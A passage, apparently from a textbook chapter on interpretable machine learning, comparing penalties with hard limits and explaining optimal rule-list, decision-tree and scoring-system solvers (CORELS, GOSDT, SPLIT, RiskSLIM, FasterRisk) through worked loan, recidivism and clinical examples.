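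The lasso's shrinkage also makes it harder to count a model's terms. In the sleep apnoea study, the lasso's final model had ten terms, but the coefficients for being female and for a body mass index of 25 or over were practically zero. Ustun and Rudin could have removed them only by choosing an arbitrary cut-off. Checklists whose coefficients can only be 0 or 1 avoid this problem because their coefficients add up to the number of terms.

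### A model that no value of C selects

A count of terms is not convex, so a penalty on it can miss models that a hard limit would find. Suppose the bank rules out a model with no terms and fits the best model with one term, with two and with three.

| Terms | Error | Error plus penalty, C = 0.05 | C = 0.10 | C = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
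| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The three-term model is best when C is below 0.10, the one-term model is best when C is above 0.10, and they tie at 0.10. Under the penalty alone, the two-term model is never best, because it beats the one-term model only when C is below 0.04 and the three-term model only when C is above 0.16. But if the bank caps the number of terms at two and keeps C close to zero, the solver returns the two-term model. This pattern of errors across the models can occur when the second and third terms are useful mainly as a pair.

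On a graph of error against size, a straight line from the one-term model to the three-term model passes through 0.20 at two terms. A penalty could select the two-term model only if its error were 0.20 or lower. *Homotopy based algorithms for ℓ0-regularized least-squares* (2014) proves more generally, for regression, that every model a penalty selects is also the best model under some cap, but that some of the best models under a cap cannot be selected by any penalty.

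This contradicts Ustun and Rudin's 2014 paper, which says that values of C between its bounds attain "all possible levels of training accuracy and interpretability". The bounds are correct, since values outside them produce nothing new, but no C attains the two-term model's combination of accuracy and size. Their similar claim about the weights on missed cases and false alarms can fail for the same reason. Their later method avoids this gap by solving the problem once for each cap. They recommend it partly because nobody can choose in advance a set of C values that would return every size; in this example, no such set exists.

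Whether the bank should care depends on why it wants a short model. If it would always trade accuracy for terms at the same rate, it has no use for the two-term model, because one of the others always offers a better trade-off. If its form has room for only two lines, it needs the two-term model. But a bank that solved the problem only for a cap of two would not learn that a third line would cut its error from 26% to 10%, so it should also solve the problem for the neighbouring sizes.

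### Tuning a penalty to meet a limit

Ramirez and colleagues find the same problem in models that vary smoothly. They adapt an example from a 2021 blog post by Jonas Degrave and Ira Korshunova:

minimise cos(x) subject to sin(x) ≤ ε, with x between 0 and π/2.

Because cos(x) falls as x rises, the best choice is the largest x within the limit. For ε = 0.5 this is π/6, or about 0.52. With a penalty, the objective becomes cos(x) + C·sin(x), which rises and then falls, so its minimum is at one end of the range. It equals 1 at x = 0 and C at x = π/2. If C is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit because sin(x) is 1. If C is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which is well within the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos(x). Even setting C to the Lagrange multiplier, about 0.58 here, gives π/2 instead of π/6.

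When a suitable C does exist, finding it can take many attempts. Ramirez and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which a small neural network had to recognise handwritten digits with at most half of its weights in use. They trained it with a weak penalty and a strong one, and then kept trying the midpoint (on a logarithmic scale) of the range that still contained the target:

| Training run | C | Weights in use |
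|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

They accepted anything within one percentage point of the target, so the search ended with a network slightly over the limit. They argue that overshooting a limit also reduces accuracy. It didn't in this experiment, at least on the training images, where every network was at least 99.96% accurate. The clear drawback was the time that seven training runs took.

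Such a search can fail badly when a model must meet several requirements at once, as Ustun and Rudin's sleep apnoea study shows. They tried the elastic net, which combines the lasso with a penalty on squared coefficients, and only 1.8% of the settings met the limits on false alarms and size. Once they added the sign constraints, no setting met all the requirements, possibly because of a numerical fault in the software. Even after finding a setting that works, the modeller normally refits the chosen model to all the data, and the same C may then produce a model that breaks a requirement.

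### The Lagrangian method

Instead of restarting with a new C each time, the modeller can let the algorithm adjust C during training. If g(f) is the quantity to limit and ε is the limit, the objective becomes

average loss of f + C · (g(f) − ε).

The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with C = 0.
2. Measure how far the model is above the limit, multiply this by a step size and add the result to C. If the model is below the limit, the result is negative and C falls, but never below zero.
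3. Adjust the model slightly in the direction that lowers the objective at the current C.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until both C and the model settle.

For the earlier problem, with loss (x − 3)² and a limit of x ≤ 1, we can start at x = 3 and C = 0, with a step size of 0.25 for x and 0.5 for C. Since x is 2 above the limit, C rises to 1, and x then falls to 2.75. Over the next two rounds, C rises to 1.88 and then 2.58, while x falls to 2.41 and then 2.06. They eventually settle at C = 4 and x = 1, the same values as before, without anyone having to guess C.

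The modeller still has to choose a step size, but a poor choice is less serious than a poor choice of fixed C. Ramirez and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 400 points and required it to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried the same 20 numbers, from 0 to 100, as fixed values of C and as step sizes. None of the fixed penalties hit the target. The closest gave an average of 75% and classified 74% of the points correctly. The Lagrangian method hit the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes, and its accuracy was 84%. They acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might have found a fixed C that worked. Adjusting C during training added about 5% to the training time for this classifier and less than 2% for the digit network.

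The basic method fails on the cosine problem, where x either swings around the solution or gets stuck at one end of the range. Ramirez and colleagues fixed this by making C respond to the current violation as well as the accumulated total, which damps the swings. With this change, the method found the right answer for every limit they tested.

It is less suitable for short scores and rule lists. Suppose the bank applied the basic method to its three models with a cap of two terms, and solved the penalised problem exactly in each round. Whenever C was below 0.10, the bank would get the three-term model, which breaks the cap, so C would rise. Above 0.10, it would get the one-term model and C would fall again, so it would never get the two-term model. For problems like this, the bank needs a solver that can take the cap as a constraint. Ramirez and colleagues likewise recommend enforcing a limit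 directly where the problem's structure allows it, as with the insurance model's monotonic curves.

### Limits that outsiders can check

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that hard limits make modellers more accountable. If a bank says its model uses at most three features, an auditor can check this, and customers can object if the bank raises the limit to six. If the bank uses a penalty, it can get the same six-feature model by lowering C, which looks like routine tuning. The auditor can still count the features but has no stated limit to compare the count with.

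The argument is strongest for neural networks. Ramirez and colleagues note that C has no meaning on its own there, and that a value that suits one network may not suit another. The argument is weaker when the loss is the error rate. A bank could announce that every line in its score prevents at least ten mistakes per 1,000 past loans, and an auditor with the data could test this by removing each line in turn and refitting the rest. But that takes much more work than counting three lines, and few customers could do it. In either case, the bank has to publish the figure before anyone can hold the bank to it.

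Ramirez and colleagues concede that penalties are often the better choice. Some qualities have no natural threshold, so a hard limit would separate acceptable from unacceptable models more sharply than the problem justifies. This applies to much of interpretability, since nobody can show that a model with ten features is clear and one with eleven is not. They also accept that a fixed penalty is simple to use and often gives adequate results. Training under constraints can oscillate or diverge, especially when the algorithm estimates the violation from small batches of data, and damping the oscillation adds more settings to tune.

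A model may also meet a hard limit on the training data and break it on new data, as the sleep apnoea score did with its limit on false alarms. Penalties are no safer. This risk applies only to limits that depend on the data, however, and most interpretability constraints concern the model itself. For example, the sleep apnoea score has ten features and whole-number points for every patient.

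## Finding the best rule list or decision tree

Once the modeller has chosen the constraints and C, a computer has to find the model. For rule lists and decision trees, the problem usually takes this form:

min over f of (share of training examples f gets wrong) + C · (size of f).

The size of a rule list is the number of if-then rules in it, not counting the default prediction for cases that no rule fits. A decision tree has a yes-or-no question at each branching point and a prediction at each end point, or leaf. Its size is the number of leaves.

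### Why greedy methods fall short

The number of possible models grows rapidly with their size. With 122 conditions, there are about 1.8 million lists of three rules and 25 billion lists of five. Finding the best decision tree is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. He and Little (2025), in *Provably optimal decision trees with arbitrary splitting rules in polynomial time*, give an algorithm that runs in polynomial time when the number of questions in the tree is fixed. In the worst case, however, their formula gives about 4 × 10²³ steps for 1,000 examples, 100 candidate questions and a tree with eight of them, which is far too many to run.

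Most software therefore builds trees greedily. CART, a method from 1984 that is still widely used, picks the question that best separates the outcomes, then repeats this within each of the two resulting groups. At the end it prunes branches that help too little, but it never changes an earlier question.

A small invented dataset shows how this goes wrong. Suppose a bank has records of 100 loans and knows three things about each applicant:

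| High debt | Guarantor | Missed payment | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | 20 | 0 |
| Yes | No | No | 2 | 10 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0 | 8 |
| No | No | No | 50 | 2 |
| No | No | Yes | 4 | 4 |

If the bank predicts that everyone will repay, it makes 24 mistakes. The best single question is about missed payments. Predicting default for the 16 applicants who missed one reduces the total to 16 mistakes. Asking only about debt, or only about guarantors, doesn't help, because most people in each resulting group repaid. But asking both identifies 20 applicants with high debt and no guarantor, 18 of whom defaulted. Predicting default for only those 20 leaves 8 mistakes.

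CART would start with missed payments and need four leaves to get down to eight mistakes, whereas a tree that starts with debt needs only three leaves.

Rudin and colleagues show the same problem on Monk 2, a standard test dataset. CART produced a tree with 16 leaves that classified 75.74% of the training examples and 69.44% of the test examples correctly. GOSDT, which searches for the best tree, produced one with nine leaves that classified 81.07% and 73.15% correctly. Someone who had only CART's tree could not have known that a smaller and more accurate one existed. The difference is often modest. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier comparisons that found an average gap of one to two percentage points between greedy and optimal trees, with gaps of up to ten points on some datasets.

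### Branch and bound, step by step

Branch and bound is a way to find the best model, and prove it is the best, without checking every candidate. Suppose the bank wants a rule list in which each rule uses one of the three features, and sets C at 0.02, so that every rule must prevent at least two mistakes. There are 16 possible lists, including the one with no rules.

The solver builds lists from the top, one rule at a time. For each partial list, it computes the share of loans that the rules so far get wrong, plus C for each rule. This is a lower bound on the objective of every longer list that begins the same way, because the first rule that fits a loan determines its prediction and later rules can't correct the mistakes.

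| First rule | Mistakes by the rule | Lower bound | Mistakes including the default | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0.24 |
| Missed payment: will default | 4 | 0.06 | 16 | 0.18 |
| High debt: will repay | 18 | 0.20 | 24 | 0.26 |
| Guarantor: will repay | 0 | 0.02 | 24 | 0.26 |

The search then goes as follows:

1. The best objective so far is 0.18. Every list that starts with high debt has an objective of at least 0.20, so the solver discards all four longer lists that begin this way.
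2. It extends the partial list with the lowest bound, which starts with the guarantor rule. Adding "high debt: will default" gives eight mistakes and an objective of 0.12, the new best. Adding "missed payment: will default" gives 0.20.
3. It extends the list that starts with missed payments. Adding high debt gives a lower bound of 0.18, so the solver discards that list. Adding the guarantor rule gives the second list from step 2 with its rules swapped. Both orders make the same predictions, so the solver keeps only one.
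4. Two lists with three rules remain. Loans in the same row of the bank's table look identical to any model, so at least 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 mistakes are unavoidable. With three rules the objective is at least 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.14, and the solver discards both lists.

After computing the objectives of only six lists, the solver has proved that 0.12 is the best possible. If it had used the bound on unavoidable mistakes from the start, it could have stopped after step 2, because no list with two rules can beat 0.12.

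### CORELS and the three-rule recidivism list

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues used these ideas in CORELS, a solver described in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017). CORELS also discards any rule that correctly classifies less than a fraction C of the examples, because such a rule can't reduce the error enough to offset its penalty.

They tested CORELS on the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who had received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. The aim was to predict who would face a new charge within two years, and 46% of them did. With 122 candidate conditions, CORELS took about a minute on average to find the best list and prove it optimal. Without the bound on unavoidable mistakes, it ran for more than two hours and hit its memory limit before finishing the proof.

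Rudin often uses one of the resulting lists as an example:

| Rule | Prediction |
|---|---|
| If aged 18–20 and male | New charge |
| Otherwise, if aged 21–23 with 2–3 prior offences | New charge |
| Otherwise, if more than 3 prior offences | New charge |
| Otherwise | No new charge |

Angelino and colleagues measured accuracy by cross-validation, with ten test sets. The lists they fitted had three or four rules and differed only slightly from the one above, for example by using ages 21–22 instead of 21–23. For COMPAS, they counted a medium or high score as a prediction of a new charge.

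| | CORELS lists | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate on test data | 33.5% | 34.0% |
| Information needed | Age, sex, prior offences | More than 130 factors |

The half-point difference is much smaller than the variation between test sets, so the two are about equally accurate. The comparison slightly favours the rule lists, because Angelino and colleagues fitted them to people from the same county and because turning a ten-point score into a yes or no loses some of its information. Neither is very accurate. Predicting no new charge for anyone would be wrong 46% of the time.

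The short rule list and COMPAS both had much higher false positive rates for black defendants than for white ones. The likely reason is easy to see for the short list, which uses only age, sex and prior offences. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had more past crimes on record, an average of 4.4 compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Because COMPAS is secret, researchers disagree about what it depends on.

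### From lists to trees

Trees are harder to optimise than lists because each question creates two groups, and both may need further questions. In 2019 Hu, Rudin and Seltzer adapted CORELS to trees. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) then introduced GOSDT, the method used in the Monk 2 example.

GOSDT treats each group of examples as a subproblem and keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best objective for it. The upper bound starts at the objective of a single leaf, and the lower bound starts at the unavoidable mistakes plus the penalty for one leaf. Among the bank's 60 applicants without high debt, a single leaf makes six mistakes, all unavoidable. Both bounds are therefore 0.08, and GOSDT has solved this subproblem without trying more questions. GOSDT drops a question as soon as the lower bounds of the two groups it creates add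 up to more than the upper bounds of another question's two groups do.

GOSDT also saves work by storing each subproblem under the examples it contains, since the best subtree depends only on those examples. In the bank's data, everyone with a guarantor has high debt, so "guarantor" and "high debt and guarantor" describe the same 20 loans. GOSDT solves this subproblem once, whereas an earlier method, DL8.5, would solve it twice because it stores subproblems under their conditions.

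He and Little argue that many earlier studies of trees with yes-or-no features reuse stored results incorrectly, and that storing them generally takes too much memory. There is some evidence against the first claim, since GOSDT, DL8.5 and a third solver based on integer programming all found the same optimal accuracies on a small dataset that Lin and colleagues constructed.

### Searching fully only near the root

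GOSDT can handle tens of thousands of examples, but it slows sharply as the number of features or the depth of the tree grows. To find parts of the search that GOSDT could skip, Babbar and colleagues generated large sets of near-best trees for six datasets. They found that a greedy method would usually have picked the same questions near the leaves, but less often near the root.

Their algorithm, SPLIT, therefore searches fully only down to a chosen lookahead depth:

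1. It considers every combination of questions down to that depth, using the same bounds as GOSDT.
2. It completes each candidate greedily and computes the objective of the whole tree.
3. It keeps the top part of the best tree and replaces the greedy branches below it with optimal ones.

A faster version, LicketySPLIT, looks only one question ahead. It completes a tree greedily from each possible first question, keeps the question whose tree has the lowest objective, and repeats the process in both groups. This is enough for the bank's loans, because if the tree starts with debt, greedy completion adds the guarantor question and the objective is 0.14, whereas a tree that starts with missed payments can't get below 0.16.

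On a dataset of bicycle rentals in Washington, GOSDT took around 1,000 seconds, SPLIT about 10 and LicketySPLIT about one. SPLIT and LicketySPLIT were often more than 100 times faster than other methods. When the best tree was very small, they could be slower than GOSDT, but then every method finished in about a second. With C at 0.001, SPLIT and LicketySPLIT both came within roughly 0.001 of the best possible training objective, equivalent to one extra mistake per 1,000 examples. Babbar and colleagues also prove that SPLIT never has a worse training objective than a greedy tree under the same limits. Unlike GOSDT, SPLIT doesn't prove that its tree is the best one.

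Several papers from 2026 develop lookahead further. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* speeds up LicketySPLIT and uses it to collect many near-best trees. *CLARITree* applies lookahead to trees that predict a number with a linear formula in each leaf. *Learned Look-Ahead Splitting Rule for CART* scores each possible split by the improvement from the whole subtree below it.

### Turning numbers into questions

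Most of these solvers accept only yes-or-no features, so the modeller has to turn a number such as income into questions like "is income above 30,000?" If 1,000 applicants all have different incomes, there are 999 ways to split them by income. Including every split guarantees that the best tree is among the candidates, but makes the search far larger.

One common shortcut allows a cut only between neighbouring examples with different outcomes. This can rule out the best tree, because a cut between two defaulters can help once later questions divide the groups on either side, even though it can't improve a single split. Lin and colleagues constructed a two-feature dataset on which this shortcut lowered the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

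*Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) takes the cuts from a black box instead. The modeller first trains an ensemble of many one-question trees, collects the cuts it uses and removes the least important ones as long as accuracy holds up. On recidivism and credit data, GOSDT with this and two related shortcuts was about as accurate as a commercial tree optimiser and ran faster. Babbar and colleagues tested the cuts on samples of 2,000 examples from four datasets. The cuts reduced the number of questions from between 3,000 and 5,000 to between 40 and 60, and SPLIT ran orders of magnitude faster with almost no change in its objective, so the method is a good default.

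Modellers can also choose the cuts themselves, which may suit readers who want familiar categories. For the recidivism data, Angelino and colleagues replaced three broad age bands with five that divided young people more finely. The first two rules in the list depend on the finer bands, so CORELS could not have found them with the original three. A proof of optimality covers only models built from the questions the modeller supplied.

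### Choosing a depth and a time to stop

The depth of a tree is the largest number of questions anyone has to answer. A tree of depth five can have up to 32 leaves. A hospital that asks patients the questions one at a time may care most about depth, while an auditor who has to read the whole tree may care more about the number of leaves. SPLIT lets the modeller both limit depth and penalise leaves. In theory, it runs fastest for a tree of depth d when the lookahead depth is (d − 1)/2, so for a tree of depth five it should search the first two levels fully.

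Exact solvers often find the best model long before they can prove that it is the best. Angelino and colleagues timed CORELS on New York police records, where the task was to predict whether officers would find a weapon on a person they stopped:

| C | Rules in the best list | Time to find it | Time to prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.002 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.008 seconds | 70 seconds |
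| 0.0025 | 6–10 | 56 seconds | 1,600 seconds |

A modeller who stops the search early may already have the best model. If GOSDT stops early, it reports the gap between the objective of the best tree it has found and the lower bound. A gap of 0.003 means no tree could improve the objective by more than the equivalent of three mistakes per 1,000 examples, and many users would stop there.

Stopping early is riskier with solvers that finish one side of the tree before they start on the other, because an interrupted run can leave a lopsided tree that is worse than a greedy one. Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen (2026), in *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features*, describe this problem in ConTree, an exact method that works directly with continuous features and is practical only to a depth of about four. Their method starts with the choices that a simple heuristic ranks highest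 and gradually allows more departures from them. At depths of four and five, it found better trees than ConTree when time was short, and with enough time it also finds the optimum.

### Telling a poor model class from a poor search

When a greedy tree predicts badly, a better tree of the same size may exist, or trees of that size may be unable to fit the data. Rudin points out that a greedy method gives the modeller no way to tell which is true.

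GOSDT's tree for Monk 2 gets about 19% of the training examples wrong, but it is optimal on the training data for its value of C, so searching longer won't help. To reduce the error, the modeller has to lower C to allow a larger tree, add better features or try a different class of models. If the solver has stopped with a large optimality gap, it makes sense to continue the search before changing anything else.

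Training a black box on the same data also helps, and Rudin accepts this as a way to find out what accuracy is achievable. If the black box does much better on test data than a tree known to be near-optimal, the tree is probably too small or its questions too coarse. In the recidivism study, CORELS had proved its lists optimal, and Angelino and colleagues found no significant difference in test accuracy between these lists and eight other methods, including random forests and support vector machines. The search was therefore not limiting accuracy, and a more complicated model would probably not have helped. The courts would need better data to predict much better.

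Domain constraints can make the search harder. A greedy method chooses one question at a time, so it has trouble enforcing a condition on the whole tree, such as a limit on the number of different features. Exact solvers can enforce such conditions, but their shortcuts may no longer be valid. For example, CORELS discards rules that cover too few examples, but this could discard the best list when the risks have to fall from one rule to the next. Falling rule lists therefore need their own bounds, even though there are fewer of them to search.

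## Finding the best scoring system or additive model

Trees and rule lists sort people into groups. Scoring systems and additive models add up a separate contribution from each feature, so the solver has to choose numbers as well as features. A risk score is a scoring system whose total converts into a probability. To find the best one, the modeller solves

min over λ of (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ·s(xᵢ))) + C · (number of features with non-zero points),

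where the points λⱼ for each feature j are a whole number from −10 to 10. A person's total is s(x) = λ₀ + λ₁x₁ + … + λ_P·x_P, and the outcome yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and −1 if it didn't. The first term is the logistic loss, and a total of s means a predicted risk of 1/(1 + exp(−s)).

With 48 features there are 21⁴⁸ ways to assign the points, or about 3 × 10⁶³. The logistic loss adds to the difficulty because, according to *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025), it is much harder to minimise with branch and bound than squared error is.

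### Reading a five-item score

Ustun and Rudin built a solver for this problem called RiskSLIM. It produced the following score for the chance that a person released from prison will be arrested again within three years:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| At least 2 prior arrests | 1 |
| At least 5 prior arrests | 1 |
| Prior arrest for breaking a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
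| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A man released at 22 with three prior arrests, one of them under a local ordinance, gets one point for having at least two arrests, one for the ordinance arrest and one for his age. His score is 3, so his predicted risk is 88.1%. If the ordinance arrest turns out to be a clerical error, his score drops to 2 and his predicted risk to 73.1%. A 45-year-old with the same three arrests scores 1 and has a predicted risk of 50%.

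The printed risks follow 1/(1 + exp(−(score − 1))), so the constant λ₀ is −1. The 22-year-old's risk is 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 88.1%. Each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by e, about 2.7. At a score of 1 the odds are even, and at 2 they are 2.7 to 1, a risk of 73.1%.

### Why rounding a regression fails

People have made scores like this since the 1920s, usually by hand or by fitting an ordinary logistic regression and rounding its coefficients. Rudin and colleagues show the danger with this example:

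[5.3, 6.1, 0.31, 0.30, 0.25, …] → [5, 6, 0, 0, 0, …]

The remaining coefficients are all 0.25 or smaller, so rounding removes every feature except the first two. Suppose a patient has the third, fourth and fifth features, and the other terms in the total cancel out. The regression gives a total of 0.86 and a risk of 70%, but the rounded score gives a total of 0 and a risk of 50%. If the modeller used a lasso penalty to get a short model, the penalty has already biased the coefficients before rounding.

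Multiplying all the coefficients by the same number before rounding can keep the small ones from becoming zero. But if a coefficient of 1 becomes 5, a feature that used to raise a person's risk from 50% to 73% now raises it to 99%. The ranking of people hardly changes, while the risks become far too extreme.

Ustun and Rudin compared these shortcuts on the records of 22,530 people released from prison, 59% of whom were arrested again. Each scoring system could use at most five features, with points from −5 to 5. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the predicted risk and the share of people with that score who were arrested again. The AUC measures only how well the scores rank people by risk. Both were calculated on people left out of the fitting.

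| Method | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Round to the nearest whole number | 7.3% | 0.555 |
| Rescale so the largest is 5, then round | 24.2% | 0.692 |
| Give every feature 1 or −1 | 21.8% | 0.698 |
| Round 1,100 regressions, improve each and keep the best | 1.4% | 0.676 |
| RiskSLIM | 2.4% | 0.699 |

Simple rounding did badly on both measures, and its final score had only one feature left. Giving every feature one point ranked people as well as RiskSLIM did, so an agency that only needed a ranking would lose almost nothing by using this old shortcut, but the choice would matter a great deal to a judge who reads the percentage. The careful form of rounding had the lowest calibration error but ranked people somewhat less accurately.

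### Cutting planes on a small example

RiskSLIM relies on the logistic loss being convex. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve. The solver can therefore replace the curve with a few tangent lines, which are much easier to minimise and give a lower bound on the true loss.

Suppose 100 patients all have the same symptom and 80 of them fall ill. The solver has to choose a whole number of points from −5 to 5 for the symptom, and there are no other terms. The average loss for λ points is

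0.8 · log(1 + exp(−λ)) + 0.2 · log(1 + exp(λ)).

The solver starts with the tangents at −5 and 5. In each round it finds the whole number where the maximum of its tangents is smallest, computes the true loss there and adds a tangent at that point.

| Round | Lower bound | Points tried | True loss | Best loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.393 | 1 | 0.513 | 0.513 |
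| 3 | 0.444 | 2 | 0.527 | 0.513 |
| 4 | 0.513 | 1 | 0.513 | 0.513 |

In the fourth round, the lower bound equals the best loss so far, which proves that one point is optimal. The solver has computed the true loss for only five of the eleven possible values. It uses the patients' records only when it computes a loss and its tangent, so for a given number of features, the running time grows in proportion to the number of patients.

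With many features, this simple version stalls. In every round, it must find the best whole-number solution for the tangents and prove that it is the best, which gets harder as the tangents accumulate. If it accepted an unproved solution, its lower bound could be wrong. On an artificial dataset with 50,000 examples and 20 features, Ustun and Rudin's simple version got stuck in round 86 and still had a poor score after six hours.

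### How RiskSLIM avoids stalling

RiskSLIM combines the tangents with branch and bound. It works on regions, which are ranges of allowed points for each feature:

1. Pick a region and minimise the tangents plus the penalty over it, allowing fractions. This is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly.
2. If the solution contains a fraction, such as 1.4 points for age, split the region into one part with at most 1 point for age and another with at least 2.
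3. If every number is whole, compute the true loss, add a tangent there and keep the score if it is the best so far.
4. Discard every region whose lower bound is no better than the best score's objective.
5. Stop when the lowest bound among the remaining regions reaches that objective, or when the gap is small enough.

The solver never has to find a perfect whole-number solution to an approximate problem. On the artificial dataset, this version came within 10% of the best objective in nine minutes and found the best score in just under four hours.

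Ustun and Rudin then made the method faster. Whenever the solver finds a fractional solution, it can round one coefficient at a time, always choosing the change that gives the lowest objective, and then adjust one point value at a time until no change lowers the objective further. Finding good scoring systems early lets the solver discard more regions. The solver also uses its bounds to tighten the limit that C puts on the number of features. If the best objective so far is 0.40, the loss can't be below 0.30 and C is 0.02, then the best scoring system has at most (0.40 − 0.30)/0.02 = 5 features.

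They gave the improved solver 20 minutes on each of six real datasets, again with at most five features:

| Predicting | Examples | Features | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 961 | 14 | 0% |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 8,124 | 113 | 0% |
| Response to a bank's marketing | 41,188 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Rearrest | 22,530 | 48 | 3.9% |
| High income | 32,561 | 36 | 9.7% |
| Spam e-mail | 4,601 | 57 | 27.8% |

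The solver proved its first two scores optimal. The number of features alone doesn't explain the differences. The mushroom data has the most features but is easy because a few of them separate the poisonous mushrooms almost perfectly, which gives the solver a tight bound. The search is slower with continuous measurements, like those in the spam data, and with highly correlated features, which make many scores almost equally good.

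### A seizure score in intensive care

Ustun and Rudin worked with the Massachusetts General Hospital on predicting seizures in critically ill patients, and used RiskSLIM to create a score called 2HELPS2B. Rudin and colleagues report that intensive care units use this score when they decide on treatment. One physician who collaborated with Rudin had spent months trying to build a score by hand, adding and removing variables and rounding coefficients, before he turned to RiskSLIM.

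Hospital use shows that doctors find such a score practical, but it doesn't show how accurate the score is. Measuring its accuracy requires a validation study on patients whose records were not used to fit the score. Rudin and colleagues recommend doing this study after building a score and before adopting it.

### FasterRisk and later methods

An hour of computing is a long time if a doctor wants to change a requirement and try again. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, gave up the proof of optimality to get scores within minutes. Their method has three stages:

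1. Build a short regression with fractional coefficients. The algorithm keeps the ten best models with one feature, extends each by a second feature, keeps the ten best of those, and continues up to the size limit.
2. Swap one feature at a time for another, and keep every model whose loss is at most 30% above the best.
3. Multiply each model's coefficients by up to 20 different numbers, round them one at a time, and keep the version with the lowest loss.

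The third stage fixes the rescaling shortcut. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the coefficients [1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23, 0.15] round to [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0], which drops three features. If they are first multiplied by 3.45, they round to [5, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1], which keeps all six. The user still adds up small whole numbers, but the risk table is calculated from the total divided by 3.45, so the risks don't become too extreme. In one of their scores for breast tumours, an extra point multiplies the odds of cancer by about 1.4, instead of 2.7 without the division.

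Liu and colleagues gave RiskSLIM 15 minutes per problem. It finished every model size they tried on the small breast cancer dataset. It ran out of time with more than four features on the income data, more than two on the recidivism data, and more than one on a set of credit records. FasterRisk was generally much faster and had a higher AUC, even when RiskSLIM got an hour. Part of that lead comes from the multiplier, which makes far more scores available. RiskSLIM's proofs cover only scores in which one point multiplies the odds by e.

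FasterRisk's first stage assumes that a good model with five features contains a good one with four, so it can miss features that are useful only together. Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how much the rounding can raise the loss, but they don't prove that the unrounded model was the best one. FasterRisk lets users limit the model's size and set a range for each coefficient, which is enough to fix signs. RiskSLIM is the better choice if the score has to meet a more complicated requirement, such as including one feature only when another is also included.

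In return, the user gets many scores to choose from. Two of the breast tumour scores had test AUCs of 0.853 and 0.859. One gives points for an oval shape, and the other has an extra age threshold at 45. A radiologist could reasonably pick whichever makes more medical sense.

Recent work mostly changes what the solver optimises. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) optimises ranking directly and limits the number of questions a person must answer, which can be lower than the number of terms. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) trains scores for the quality of the decisions they lead to. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a 2024 method by Molero-Río and D'Ambrosio that chooses the cut-offs for continuous features together with the points,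 so the modeller doesn't have to fix them beforehand.

*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) uses language models to build the score. It objects that scores from RiskSLIM and FasterRisk, unlike bedside checklists, don't make every item count for one point. That is true with their usual settings, but a RiskSLIM user can get a checklist by allowing only 0 and 1 as points.

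### From points to curves

A score with several age thresholds already contains a simple curve for age. An additive model extends this to every feature, with weights that don't have to be whole numbers. For a yes-or-no outcome with predicted risk p, the constant and the functions add up to log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Each function can be a sum of steps:

s(x) = c₁·[x > θ₁] + c₂·[x > θ₂] + …

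A bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the function for age has steps of 0.4 at 40, 0.6 at 60 and 0.5 at 75. A 65-year-old has passed the first two, so age adds 1.0 to the total. If all the steps go in the same direction, requiring c ≥ 0 for every weight is enough to make the function monotonic, so it never falls as age rises. If the weights are whole numbers and most are zero, the model is a scoring system.

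With hundreds of possible steps per feature, the modeller needs penalties to keep the curves readable:

min of average loss + C₁ · (total roughness of the functions) + C₂ · (number of functions that aren't flat).

One measure of a step function's roughness is the sum of its squared weights. A rise of 1.5 adds 2.25 to this sum if it happens in one step, but only 0.75 if it is split into three steps of 0.5. The sum of absolute weights would be 1.5 in both cases, so it penalises a curve for going up and down but not for rising abruptly. To limit the number of functions, many methods use a lasso-type penalty, which introduces bias in very short models.

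Smoothing can also hide a real effect. Rudin and colleagues describe an additive model in which mortality jumped around retirement age. A strong roughness penalty would have turned the jump into a gentle slope. They suggest that a smooth rising curve plus one step at retirement might be easier to interpret, but modellers still have to design such combinations by hand.

### Boosted models and their jagged curves

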